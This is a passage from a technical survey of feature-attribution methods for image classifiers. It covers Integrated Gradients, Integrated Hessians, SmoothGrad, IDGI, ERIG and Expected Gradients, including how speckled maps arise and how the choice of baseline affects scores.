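Since the formula ignores adjacency, spatial knowledge has to come from somewhere else:

- The network's gradients carry some, because a convolutional filter covers neighbouring pixels and links their gradients.
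- A baseline can carry some. Blurring a photograph mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and blurring a shuffled photograph gives a different result from shuffling a blurred one.
- A path can do the same, for example by starting from a blurred photograph and sharpening it gradually.
- The method can score regions instead of single pixels.

Standard IG, which uses a black baseline and a straight-line path, has only the first of these. Its maps can still show object outlines because the factor x − x′ copies the photograph's brightness into the scores. A recognizable outline is therefore weak evidence that the classifier used the object's shape.

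### Integrated Hessians

Since one number per pixel can't describe an interaction, Janizek and colleagues give a number to each pair. The IG score of pixel i is itself a function of the image, so they apply IG to that function and obtain the contribution of pixel j to pixel i's score. For two different pixels the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\;d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

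The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Each pixel also has its own entry, Γᵢᵢ, equal to its IG score minus the sum of its entries with all other pixels. All the entries sum to F(x) − F(x′).

In the two basic cases, the mixed second derivative is constant and the integral of αβ is 1/4. When both pixels are needed, Γ₁₂ = 1/4, and each pixel's own term is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. When either pixel suffices, Γ₁₂ = −1/4, and each pixel's own term is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The sign of Γ₁₂ therefore distinguishes the two cases, which IG could not do.

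ReLU networks need an extra step. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), another score that needs both pixels, the second derivative is zero except at the kink, so sampling points along the line detects no interaction. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz}), a smooth curve. As β grows, the curve approaches ReLU and the pair entry tends to about 0.17. The network needs no retraining, but its smoothed version only approximates the original, and a closer approximation takes more computation. For a network with one layer and d inputs, they prove that a number of sample points proportional to dβ² is enough for a given accuracy.

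The main obstacle for images is the number of pairs. The 150,528 inputs of Inception V1 form

$$\frac{150{,}528 \times 150{,}527}{2} = 11{,}329{,}264{,}128$$

pairs. At four bytes each, the entries for one photograph would fill about 45 gigabytes. The largest model in the timing tests by Janizek and colleagues had 500 inputs, or 124,750 pairs, and their applications were to text and to combinations of cancer drugs. For images it is more practical to choose one pixel and compute its interactions with all the others, which takes only a single row of the Hessian at each sample point.

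### Sharing out the synergies

Integrated Hessians has an odd feature. In x₁x₂ neither pixel achieves anything alone, yet each gets an entry of 1/4 for itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace this to the way the method divides up joint effects, which they call synergies. The synergy of a single pixel is its solo effect. The synergy of a pair is what remains after subtracting the solo effects:

$$\phi_{\{i,j\}} = F(x_{\{i,j\}}) - F(x_{\{i\}}) - F(x_{\{j\}}) + F(x'),$$

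where x with a subscript is an image in which only the listed pixels have their photograph values and the rest stay at the baseline. Larger groups follow the same pattern, each group's synergy being what its smaller groups leave unexplained. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function splits into synergies in exactly one way.

| Class score | IG, each pixel | Integrated Hessians: own entry, Γ₁₂ | Synergy: single pixel, pair |
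|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | 1, −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 1/2, −1/2 | 1, −2 |

Γ₁₂ counts twice towards the total, because Γ₂₁ has the same value.

Attribution methods differ in how they divide these synergies among pixels. The Shapley value splits each synergy equally among its members, while IG splits each polynomial term in proportion to each pixel's exponent. In the first row of the table, IG gives each pixel half of the pair's synergy of 1. In the second row, each pixel gets 1 of its own plus half of the pair's synergy of −1. Each pixel therefore scores 1/2 in both rows, and the map can't distinguish them because it shows only these totals.

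Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a corrected version of Integrated Hessians that gives single pixels and pairs their full synergies and divides only the synergies of larger groups. The number of synergies is a practical problem, because n pixels form 2ⁿ groups. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also accept that methods of this kind may be unsuitable for a model with no baseline to represent missing pixels.

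### Interactions change with context

A pair's interaction can even reverse when other pixels change. Suppose a class score needs any two of three pixels:

$$F = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3 .$$

If pixel 3 is black, this reduces to x₁x₂, and pixels 1 and 2 are both needed. If pixel 3 is bright, it becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and either of them is enough.

A method that scores only pairs has to summarize both situations in one number, and different methods give different numbers. From a black baseline, the pair's synergy is 1 and the synergy of the group of three is −2. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs, which divides a larger group's synergy equally among the pairs inside it, gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Integrated Hessians gives 1/18, counting both entries, which is close to no interaction. Interaction scores therefore still depend partly on the choice of method, as pixel scores do.

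One response is to score each pair's interaction separately for each number of other inputs present, as *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does. In the three-pixel example, the score is 1 with no other pixels present and −1 with one. Another response is to score larger groups. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) builds a general theory in which Integrated Hessians is the second-order case, but its experiments are preliminary, and 150,528 inputs already form about 570 trillion groups of three.

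Building up one important group of pixels takes less computation. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) introduces MoXI, which adds pixels one at a time and accounts for how each candidate interacts with those already chosen. A redundant pixel then adds little, as in Greedy PIG. Exact Shapley values would need a number of network runs that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Even MoXI works with patches in practice.

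### Finding interacting sets in photographs

In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) look for interactions between single pixel values in full-size photographs. Their method divides the photograph into regions with Segment Anything, a segmentation model, and starts a set in each region from the value with the highest IG score. It computes that value's row of the Hessian, which contains its mixed second derivatives with the other values, and adds the values for which this derivative exceeds 0.5. It then repeats the step from the strongest of the added values, up to a limit of 2,000 values per set. A path integral scores each set as a whole, and the final map combines five sets.

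The maps were tested with ROAD, which replaces the highest-scored pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means a better map. Each result is the average for 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet or from CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

| Data and network | IG | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets without segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
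| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

H-Sets beats IG in all eight rows, but in only four without the segmentation model. Much of its advantage on the bird photographs therefore seems to come from the regions that model supplies, and the strength of the interactions seems to matter less. On ImageNet with MobileNetV3, the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8.

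The threshold also admits only positive second derivatives. If either of two pixels is enough on its own, their second derivative is −1, so they do not count as interacting. And the method takes the Hessian at the photograph, where the class score may be flat. For the texture classifier above, min(2m, 1), all second derivatives there are zero. Because flat regions weaken the Hessian, Mehrotra and colleagues use it only to find the sets, not to score them, but a set that the search misses never gets a score.

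The set scores use absolute values of the gradient along the path, so the method is not linear, although Mehrotra and colleagues list linearity among its properties. Linearity requires F and −F to get opposite scores, but here they get the same ones. A high score therefore means that the class score is sensitive to the set, whether the set raises or lowers it. The computation takes about 25 seconds per image for VGG16 on the bird photographs.

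## Why are the maps of convolutional networks speckled, and does cleaning the gradients help?

Attribution maps of convolutional networks often look speckled, with high scores scattered among neighbouring pixels that look almost the same. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations in *SmoothGrad*. The map may be right because the classifier depends on scattered pixels, or the speckle may be noise caused by fluctuations in the gradient that have little to do with which pixels matter. Researchers have since traced some of the speckle to the network's architecture and some to the path, and have proposed several ways to remove it.

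### Pooling and strides

Suppose a max-pooling layer covers a 2 × 2 block with values 0.80, 0.79, 0.30 and 0.10, so it outputs 0.80. A slight rise in the largest value raises the output by the same amount, while a slight rise in any of the others leaves it unchanged. The first position therefore receives the block's whole gradient on the backward pass. With average pooling, each position would receive a quarter of the gradient.

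| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Share of gradient, max pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of gradient, average pooling | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Max pooling, if position 2 rises to 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the output has changed by only 0.01, but the whole gradient has moved to a different position.

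Averaging gradients along IG's path does not necessarily even this out. In a ReLU network without biases, with black encoded as zero, darkening the photograph scales every value in the network by the same factor. The largest value in each block therefore stays in the same place all along the path, and the averaging has no effect. Real networks have biases, so the largest value does sometimes move.

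Strides, the distances a filter moves between positions, add a pattern of their own. A filter three positions wide that moves two at a time covers positions 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. Apart from the edges, it covers odd positions twice and even positions once. If all the weights and all the incoming gradients equal 1, the gradients from position 2 onwards are 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions the counts multiply:

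$$\begin{matrix}4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\\4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\end{matrix}$$

The uneven coverage produces a checkerboard pattern. Other filter weights can strengthen or weaken the pattern, and a filter four positions wide would cover every position equally often. Averaging over many images doesn't remove the pattern, because the coverage depends on position and not on the photograph.

### Filtering out the fine detail

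Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured these effects in *Saliency Strikes Back* with the Fourier transform, which splits a map into wave patterns from broad (low frequencies) to fine (high frequencies). Across 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more power in the high frequencies than maps from methods that only hide parts of the image and record how the prediction changes.

They then traced the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50, layer by layer. The share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 behaved much the same way, so the pattern doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The high frequencies were clearly weaker with average pooling, but in the ResNet this swap also replaced strided convolutions, so it doesn't separate the effect of max pooling from that of strides. The same experiment on VGG-16, whose convolutions move one position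 at a time, gives clearer evidence that max pooling adds high frequencies. In VGG-16, max pooling that moved one position at a time also added less fine detail than max pooling that moved two or four, so stride matters too.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the fine detail carries information. For a small change ε to the image, the gradient predicts

$$F(x+\varepsilon)\approx F(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla F(x).$$

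Removing the high frequencies from the gradient hardly affected the error of this prediction, whereas shuffling the gradient or setting it to zero greatly increased it. This result is their best evidence that the speckle is uninformative, because it doesn't rely on any score for attribution maps.

FORGrad cleans the gradient by removing frequencies above a cut-off before the attribution method uses it. The cut-off for each network and method is the one that gave the highest insertion score minus deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. The same difference was then measured on 1,280 other photographs. The table includes SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph.

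| Network | Plain gradient | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.37 |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

RISE, which hides random parts of the image, was the best competitor on ResNet-50, scoring 0.41. It took 626 seconds per 100 images, compared with 41 for filtered IG.

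The gains on ResNet-50 are large, but the cut-off was chosen to maximize the same score used to measure them. Using separate photographs reduces the risk that the cut-off suits only the first set, but the score itself may still favour smooth maps. Other tests of IG on ResNet-50 showed no such gain. A fidelity measure that correlates pixel scores with the effect of removing random sets of pixels fell from 0.39 to 0.38, though Muzellec and colleagues think this measure favours high frequencies. The map also became slightly more sensitive to noise in the photograph. When the researchers replaced removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, IG's insertion-minus-deletion score rose only from 0.06 to 0.07, while the plain gradient's still rose from 0.17 to 0.28.

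Filtering lowered the score for IG on ConvNeXt, apparently because the chosen cut-off did not work as well on new photographs as on the tuning photographs. It could not have lowered the score on the tuning photographs, since the search for a cut-off included the option of no filtering. The gains on ViT were smaller, which fits the architectural explanation because ViT has no pooling between its layers.

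FORGrad also violates some of IG's axioms. The filter blends each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours, so a pixel that has no effect on the classifier's output can receive a nonzero score, and the scores need not sum to F(x) − F(x′).

### Gradients that change from image to image

Depth is another possible source of noise. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how the gradient varies between inputs in networks with random weights. Their simplest network takes one number as input and has 200 ReLU units per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifts like a random walk as the input changes, so nearby inputs have similar gradients, but with 24 layers the gradient looks like white noise.

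Their analysis assumes that each input activates half the units in a layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Half the units that are active for one input are then also active for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer:

$$\text{correlation}=\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to (3/4)^L, where L is the number of layers, or 0.06 after ten layers. When the network also uses batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

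The result applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as a network learns. It also concerns typical pairs of inputs, whereas two nearly identical photographs activate mostly the same units. The result is therefore weak evidence about speckle in a trained classifier. Muzellec and colleagues later found that the gradients of trained and untrained ResNets had similar frequency profiles, which suggests that training leaves much of the fine detail in the gradients. But they measured how a single gradient varies across pixels, not how gradients vary between inputs.

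Smilkov and colleagues gave a trained Inception network a series of images that changed in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply along the way.

Maps can therefore change even when the photograph looks the same. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, start from a finding by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), who made invisible changes to photographs that drastically altered gradient-based maps but not the predictions. This can happen to IG with the function F = max(x₁, x₂), for which the images (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) look alike and have the same class score. From a black baseline, IG gives the pixels in the first image scores of 1 and 0, and those in the second 0 and 1.

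Myana and colleagues ran a similar attack on six newer networks, searching for small changes to the photograph that altered the map most without changing the predicted class. For the median image, the relative change in the IG map was 117 times the relative change in the photograph on ResNet-101 and 52 times on ViT-Base. ViT-Base has no pooling, so removing pooling doesn't solve the problem.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

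*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* helps explain why the flat stretch of the path dominates the IG map. On Inception-v3, the class score made 90 percent of its rise in the first 28 percent of the path, on average. Gradients on the flat remainder were smaller, but there were many more of them. In absolute value, the pixel scores from the flat stretch were on average 2.5 times as large as those from the rise. For VGG-19, where the same rise took 49 percent of the path, the ratio was 1.8.

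*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* also introduced Split IG, which keeps only the scores from the rise and so accounts for 90 percent of the change in the class score. The paper's test compares removing the highest-scored pixels first with removing the lowest-scored first. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for the rise, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for the flat stretch. The scores from the rise also changed less when the photograph changed slightly.

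Later methods build on this diagnosis. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the class score changes quickly. Guided IG and *IG2* (2024) change the path.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to n copies of the photograph and averages their gradients:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla F(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

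In the 2 × 2 block above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes position 1 the largest in about 53 percent of copies and position 2 the largest in 47 percent. The averaged gradients are about 0.53, 0.47, 0 and 0. If the second value rises to 0.81, the first two averaged gradients swap, a far smaller change than before.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement from using more than 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye on 200 random photographs and found them more coherent than those of IG or the plain gradient. The same averaging works with IG, but 50 copies with 50 steps each require 2,500 gradients.

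The average gradient over noisy copies of an image is the gradient of the average class score over those copies, so SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the classifier. A pixel the classifier doesn't use still scores zero, because its gradient is zero in every copy. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) develops a general theory of why adding noise to the image reduces noise in the gradient map.

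SmoothGrad also introduces noise of its own. A fully white pixel is at the top of its range, so half of its noisy values are impossible in a real photograph. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such values as a source of noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, and the proportion of these values reached 12.6 percent in its experiment. Averaging over noisy copies also doesn't remove patterns tied to fixed positions, such as the checkerboard from strides. This may be one reason SmoothGrad gained so much from FORGrad's filter on ResNet-50.

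### IDGI

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path but change how each step divides its credit. If x₀, x₁, … are the images on the path and g_j is the gradient at x_j, pixel i scores

$$A_i=\sum_j \frac{g_{j,i}^2}{\sum_k g_{j,k}^2}\,\big(F(x_{j+1})-F(x_j)\big).$$

IDGI thus divides the change in the class score at each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. The geometric argument for this is that any step on the path can be replaced by a move along the gradient, which produces the whole change in the score, and a second move that leaves the score the same. Yang, Wang and Bilgic regard the credit from the second move as noise. Where the score doesn't change along the path, IDGI gives the pixels no credit, whereas IG can give them positive and negative scores that cancel.

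But credit that cancels isn't always noise. Suppose F = 3x₁ − x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 1). The pixels act separately, so every path method gives them scores of 3 and −1. IDGI divides the total of 2 in the ratio 9 to 1, giving 1.8 and 0.2, so the second pixel gets a positive attribution even though it lowers the class score.

The formula also makes the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) however few steps are used, so users can no longer tell from a gap in the total that the calculation needs more steps. Yang, Wang and Bilgic acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity. It does satisfy the dummy property, since a pixel whose gradient is zero gets a share of zero.

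IDGI raised the insertion scores of all three path methods tested, on all eleven ImageNet classifiers. The tests used 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified photographs for each classifier. For IG, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478 on Inception-v3 and from 0.217 to 0.338 on VGG-16. IDGI also improved measures of how well the maps matched the marked location of the object.

### ERIG

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method of Myana and colleagues, replaces IDGI's shares with a softmax of the squared gradients:

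$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k^2/\tau)},\qquad A_i=\sum_j w_{j,i}\,\big(F(x_{j+1})-F(x_j)\big).$$

The temperature τ controls how evenly each step spreads credit across the pixels. A low τ concentrates credit on the pixels with the largest gradients, while a very high τ gives every pixel nearly the same share. The softmax gives the most even weights that keep the weighted average of the squared gradients above a chosen level. Myana and colleagues use τ = 3, which worked well across several networks.

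Myana and colleagues prove a bound on how much a small change to the photograph can alter the map. One part of the bound comes from the change in the class score along the path and doesn't depend on τ. The other comes from the change in the weights and shrinks in proportion to 1/(2τ). The proof assumes that the gradient has no sudden jumps, but the gradients of ReLU networks do jump, so they apply the theorem to a slightly smoothed version of the network. The less they smooth it, the faster its gradient can change near a kink, and the weaker the bound becomes.

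Averaged over eleven networks and two datasets, ERIG was about 24 percent better than the next-best method at locating objects and about 47 times as stable. It made little difference on scores that depend only on the ranking of pixels, where it led by an average of 0.44 percent on ImageNet and trailed by 0.40 percent on photographs of pets.

Two of the three measures behind the stability figure use the absolute change in the map, so they favour methods with small scores, such as ERIG, which spreads credit thinly over the whole image. ERIG's lead over the next-best method on ImageNet was 31 to 200 times on one of these measures, but 1.4 to 13 times on the third measure, which allows for the size of the scores. A very high temperature would give an almost uniform map, which would be highly stable but wouldn't show which pixels mattered. Myana and colleagues caution that stability doesn't guarantee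 faithfulness.

The localization results also depend on the choice of test. On ResNet-101, Myana and colleagues found an overlap between map and object of 0.162 for ERIG, 0.078 for IG and 0.021 for IDGI, even though Yang, Wang and Bilgic had found that IDGI improves localization. Yang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each map, whereas Myana and colleagues scaled each map from 0 to 1 and averaged over fixed thresholds. IDGI puts much of its credit on a few pixels, so few other pixels pass a fixed threshold after scaling.

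### Credit for unused pixels

The softmax also gives a positive weight to a pixel whose gradient is zero, since exp(0) = 1. ERIG can therefore violate the dummy property. The table extends the example F = 3x₁ − x₂ with a third pixel, which goes from 0 to 1 like the others but is never used by the classifier.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Unused pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
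| IDGI | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 1.79 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Signed ERIG, τ = 3 | 1.79 | −0.12 | 0 | 1.66 |

A single unused pixel gets very little credit in a full-size photograph, but many unused pixels together can get a lot. Suppose a classifier ignores the outer 16 pixels on every side of a 224 × 224 image. This border contains 27 percent of the pixels. If the class score rises steadily and the squared gradients are small compared with τ, the border gets close to 27 percent of the credit.

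Myana and colleagues discuss the loss of signs but not the dummy property. They test a version of ERIG that multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. This also fixes the problem with unused pixels, because the sign of zero is zero, but the scores no longer sum to the change in the class score. The signed version located objects better by the overlap measure on all six ImageNet networks. But it had worse insertion and deletion scores and was less stable, so they kept the unsigned version as the default.

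ERIG also depends on the units of the pixel values. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every gradient by 255 and every squared gradient by 65,025. If τ stays the same, ERIG's map becomes almost uniform. IG and IDGI give the same map on either scale.

### Noise or a true picture of the model?

The speckle is accurate in one sense, because the class score does respond irregularly to tiny changes. The experiments with average pooling show that changing the model can change the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues also found that training a network on noisy images made its gradient maps cleaner.

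But most users want to know what supports the prediction. If two neighbouring values in a max-pooling block are almost tied, it makes little practical difference which one gets the credit. For these users the speckle is mostly noise, and the test by Muzellec and colleagues supports removing it.

There is less reason to clean the gradients when we want to know whether small changes to an image could mislead the classifier. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, and that people have used this to construct images that fool a network. Smoothing can hide those pixels. Replacing max pooling or training with noise avoids this problem by making the network itself more regular, but the map then explains a different classifier.

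## How much does the choice of baseline decide?

Because the pixel scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the choice of baseline determines what the map explains. In the fireboat example, a black baseline with a logit of 1 gave a total of 11. If the baseline were instead the same scene without the water jets, with a logit of 9, the total would be 3, and only the pixels that showed the jets could receive credit.

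The baseline can affect test results as much as the method does. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's method, which follows a different path, beat IG by 0.189 with the all-zero baseline but by only 0.010 with the blurred one.

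### An edge detector

Suppose a class score is f = max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is positive when the first pixel is brighter than the second. The image is (1, 0), a bright pixel beside a dark one, so f = 1. Any baseline of a single colour scores 0, so the attributions sum to 1.

From a black baseline, the images on the straight line are (α, 0). Only the bright pixel changes, so it gets all the credit. From a white baseline they are (1, 1 − α), and only the dark pixel changes. Its gradient is −1 and its value falls by 1, so it scores 1.

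| Baseline | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the black and white maps | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mid-grey, (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The detector responds to the contrast between the pixels, which neither the black-baseline map nor the white-baseline map shows. Someone who saw only the black-baseline map might conclude that the dark pixel doesn't matter, although brightening it would reduce the score to 0. The average shows that both pixels matter, but not that the effect of each depends on the other. The function x₁ − x₂, without the cut-off at zero, gives the same four rows even though each of its pixels has an effect that doesn't depend on the other.

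### Dark objects and black baselines

The dark pixel scores zero from a black baseline because IG multiplies the average gradient by x_i − x′_i. Any pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero, however strongly the classifier responds to it. This problem is called baseline blindness. The same multiplication shrinks the scores of pixels close to the baseline's value. With a black baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.05 needs twenty times the average gradient of a white pixel to get the same score.

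Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show that IG with a black baseline gives no credit to the centre of a black beetle in a photograph and highlights the bright background. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, find the same problem with the black parts of a killer whale.

In medical images, dark areas can be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can show up as missing pressure waves. The areas where waves are missing have low values, so a black baseline suppresses attribution where it should be largest.

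IG gives no credit to a feature whose value equals the baseline. This is intended when that value means the feature is missing, but with a black baseline it also excludes the black pixels of a killer whale, which are evidence. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zero, IG would attribute none of a high-risk prediction to that reading.

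Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image as a baseline. They argue that zero is the natural reference for pixel values, as a stationary road is for a car's speed. They also note that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, so a map means little unless its baseline is stated. The detector's behavior is a good reason to report the baseline but a weaker reason to make it black, since black pixels can themselves be evidence for a class. An all-zero image also may not be black, as in Kavak and Wachinger's work, where pixel values run from −1 to 1 and zero is mid-grey.

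### What "missing" can mean

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline to have a class score near zero and convey a complete absence of signal. They thought either a black image or random noise would work, though black might give cleaner edges. Sturmfels and colleagues compare a wider range of baselines, which represent a missing pixel in different ways.

| Baseline | What "missing" means | Main weakness |
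|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | The pixel has one fixed colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Blurred photograph | Fine detail is gone | Smooth areas barely change, so they get little credit |
| Most distant image | The pixel takes the extreme value farthest from its own | The baseline still contains the photograph's shapes, like a crude negative |
| Uniform noise | The pixel could have any value | Some pixels match the baseline by chance |
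| Gaussian noise around the photograph | The pixel's value is uncertain | Weak noise leaves the object recognizable |
| Training images | The pixel could come from any other photograph | The baselines contain unrelated objects |

Blurring may not help with the beetle. If its black centre is wider than the blur, the centre stays black in the baseline and still scores zero. Using the most distant image as the baseline makes every pixel change by at least half the brightness range, but a pixel of brightness 0.49 then starts from white while its neighbour at 0.51 starts from black.

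Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs with an Inception V4 network, replacing the highest-scored pixels and measuring how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. Blur did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of replacement pixels can change which method wins, even for linear models. When Sturmfels and colleagues replaced a box around the attribution map's centre of mass, all the baselines did only slightly better than random scores, and the researchers did not name a best one.

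### Expected Gradients

A single random baseline can match some pixels by chance, but averaging over many baselines reduces this problem. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned the idea into a method called Expected Gradients. It averages IG over baselines from a distribution D, usually the training images:

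$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\int \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\,p_D(x')\,dx'=\mathop{\mathbb E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The right-hand form leads to a simple sampling procedure:

1. Draw a training image x′ and a number α between 0 and 1, both at random.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply it by x − x′, pixel by pixel.
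3. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

Expected Gradients needs one gradient per draw. Running IG in full from 100 baselines, with 50 steps each, would need 5,000 gradients. But Expected Gradients converges more slowly than IG with one baseline, because both the baseline and the position on the path vary between draws. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws for their maps.

Erion and colleagues tested both methods on synthetic data with correlated features, and Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins. Kavak and Wachinger instead draw the baselines from clipped Gaussian noise, which requires no training data.

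### What averaging changes

Completeness still holds, but the reference point is now an average of class scores:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x)=F(x)-\mathbb E_{x'\sim D}\,[F(x')].$$

For the edge detector, a baseline of uniform noise scores 1/6 on average. The attributions therefore sum to 5/6, and each pixel gets 5/12.

Averaging over baselines doesn't always remove baseline blindness. If F is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_i, Expected Gradients gives pixel i a score of w_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the pixel's average value across the baselines. A pixel whose value equals μ_i therefore scores zero, even if w_i is large.

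The same can happen with the average of black and white baselines that Kapishnikov and colleagues use. They chose it because a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1, which gives every pixel the same total weight. But the contributions measured from the two baselines can have opposite signs. If the model is a weighted sum of pixels, a mid-grey pixel with coefficient w_i contributes w_i/2 from black and −w_i/2 from white, so its average attribution is zero.

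Erion and colleagues list symmetry among the method's properties, but it also holds only if swapping the two pixels leaves the baseline distribution unchanged. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂, both pixels are equally bright, and the training photographs tend to be brighter at the top. The upper pixel then gets less credit than the lower one.

Interactions make the average over baselines different from IG with the average baseline. For F = x₁x₂, the integral gives

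$$\mathrm{EG}_1=\tfrac12\Big[(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2+\mu_2)-\mathrm{Cov}(x'_1,x'_2)\Big].$$

Without the covariance, this would be the IG score with the average image as the baseline. The covariance is zero for independent noise but usually positive for neighbouring pixels in photographs, because they tend to be bright or dark together. The next table gives each pixel's score in the image (1, 1), for the class scores x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

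| Baselines | Both pixels needed | Either pixel suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uniform noise, pixels independent | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Uniform noise, both pixels always equal | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Averaging over noise baselines separates the two cases, which a black baseline doesn't do. A random baseline often already has one fairly bright pixel, so if either pixel is enough, there is little left to add and both scores are low. But a low score doesn't prove that the pixels are redundant. With independent noise, the function (x₁ + x₂)/4, in which each pixel has a weak effect, also gives each pixel 1/8.

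### Baselines chosen for each image

Expected Gradients gives every baseline equal weight, even if some suit the photograph better than others. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, weight them instead:

$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x^{(k)}),\qquad w_k\propto\frac{1}{D_k}.$$

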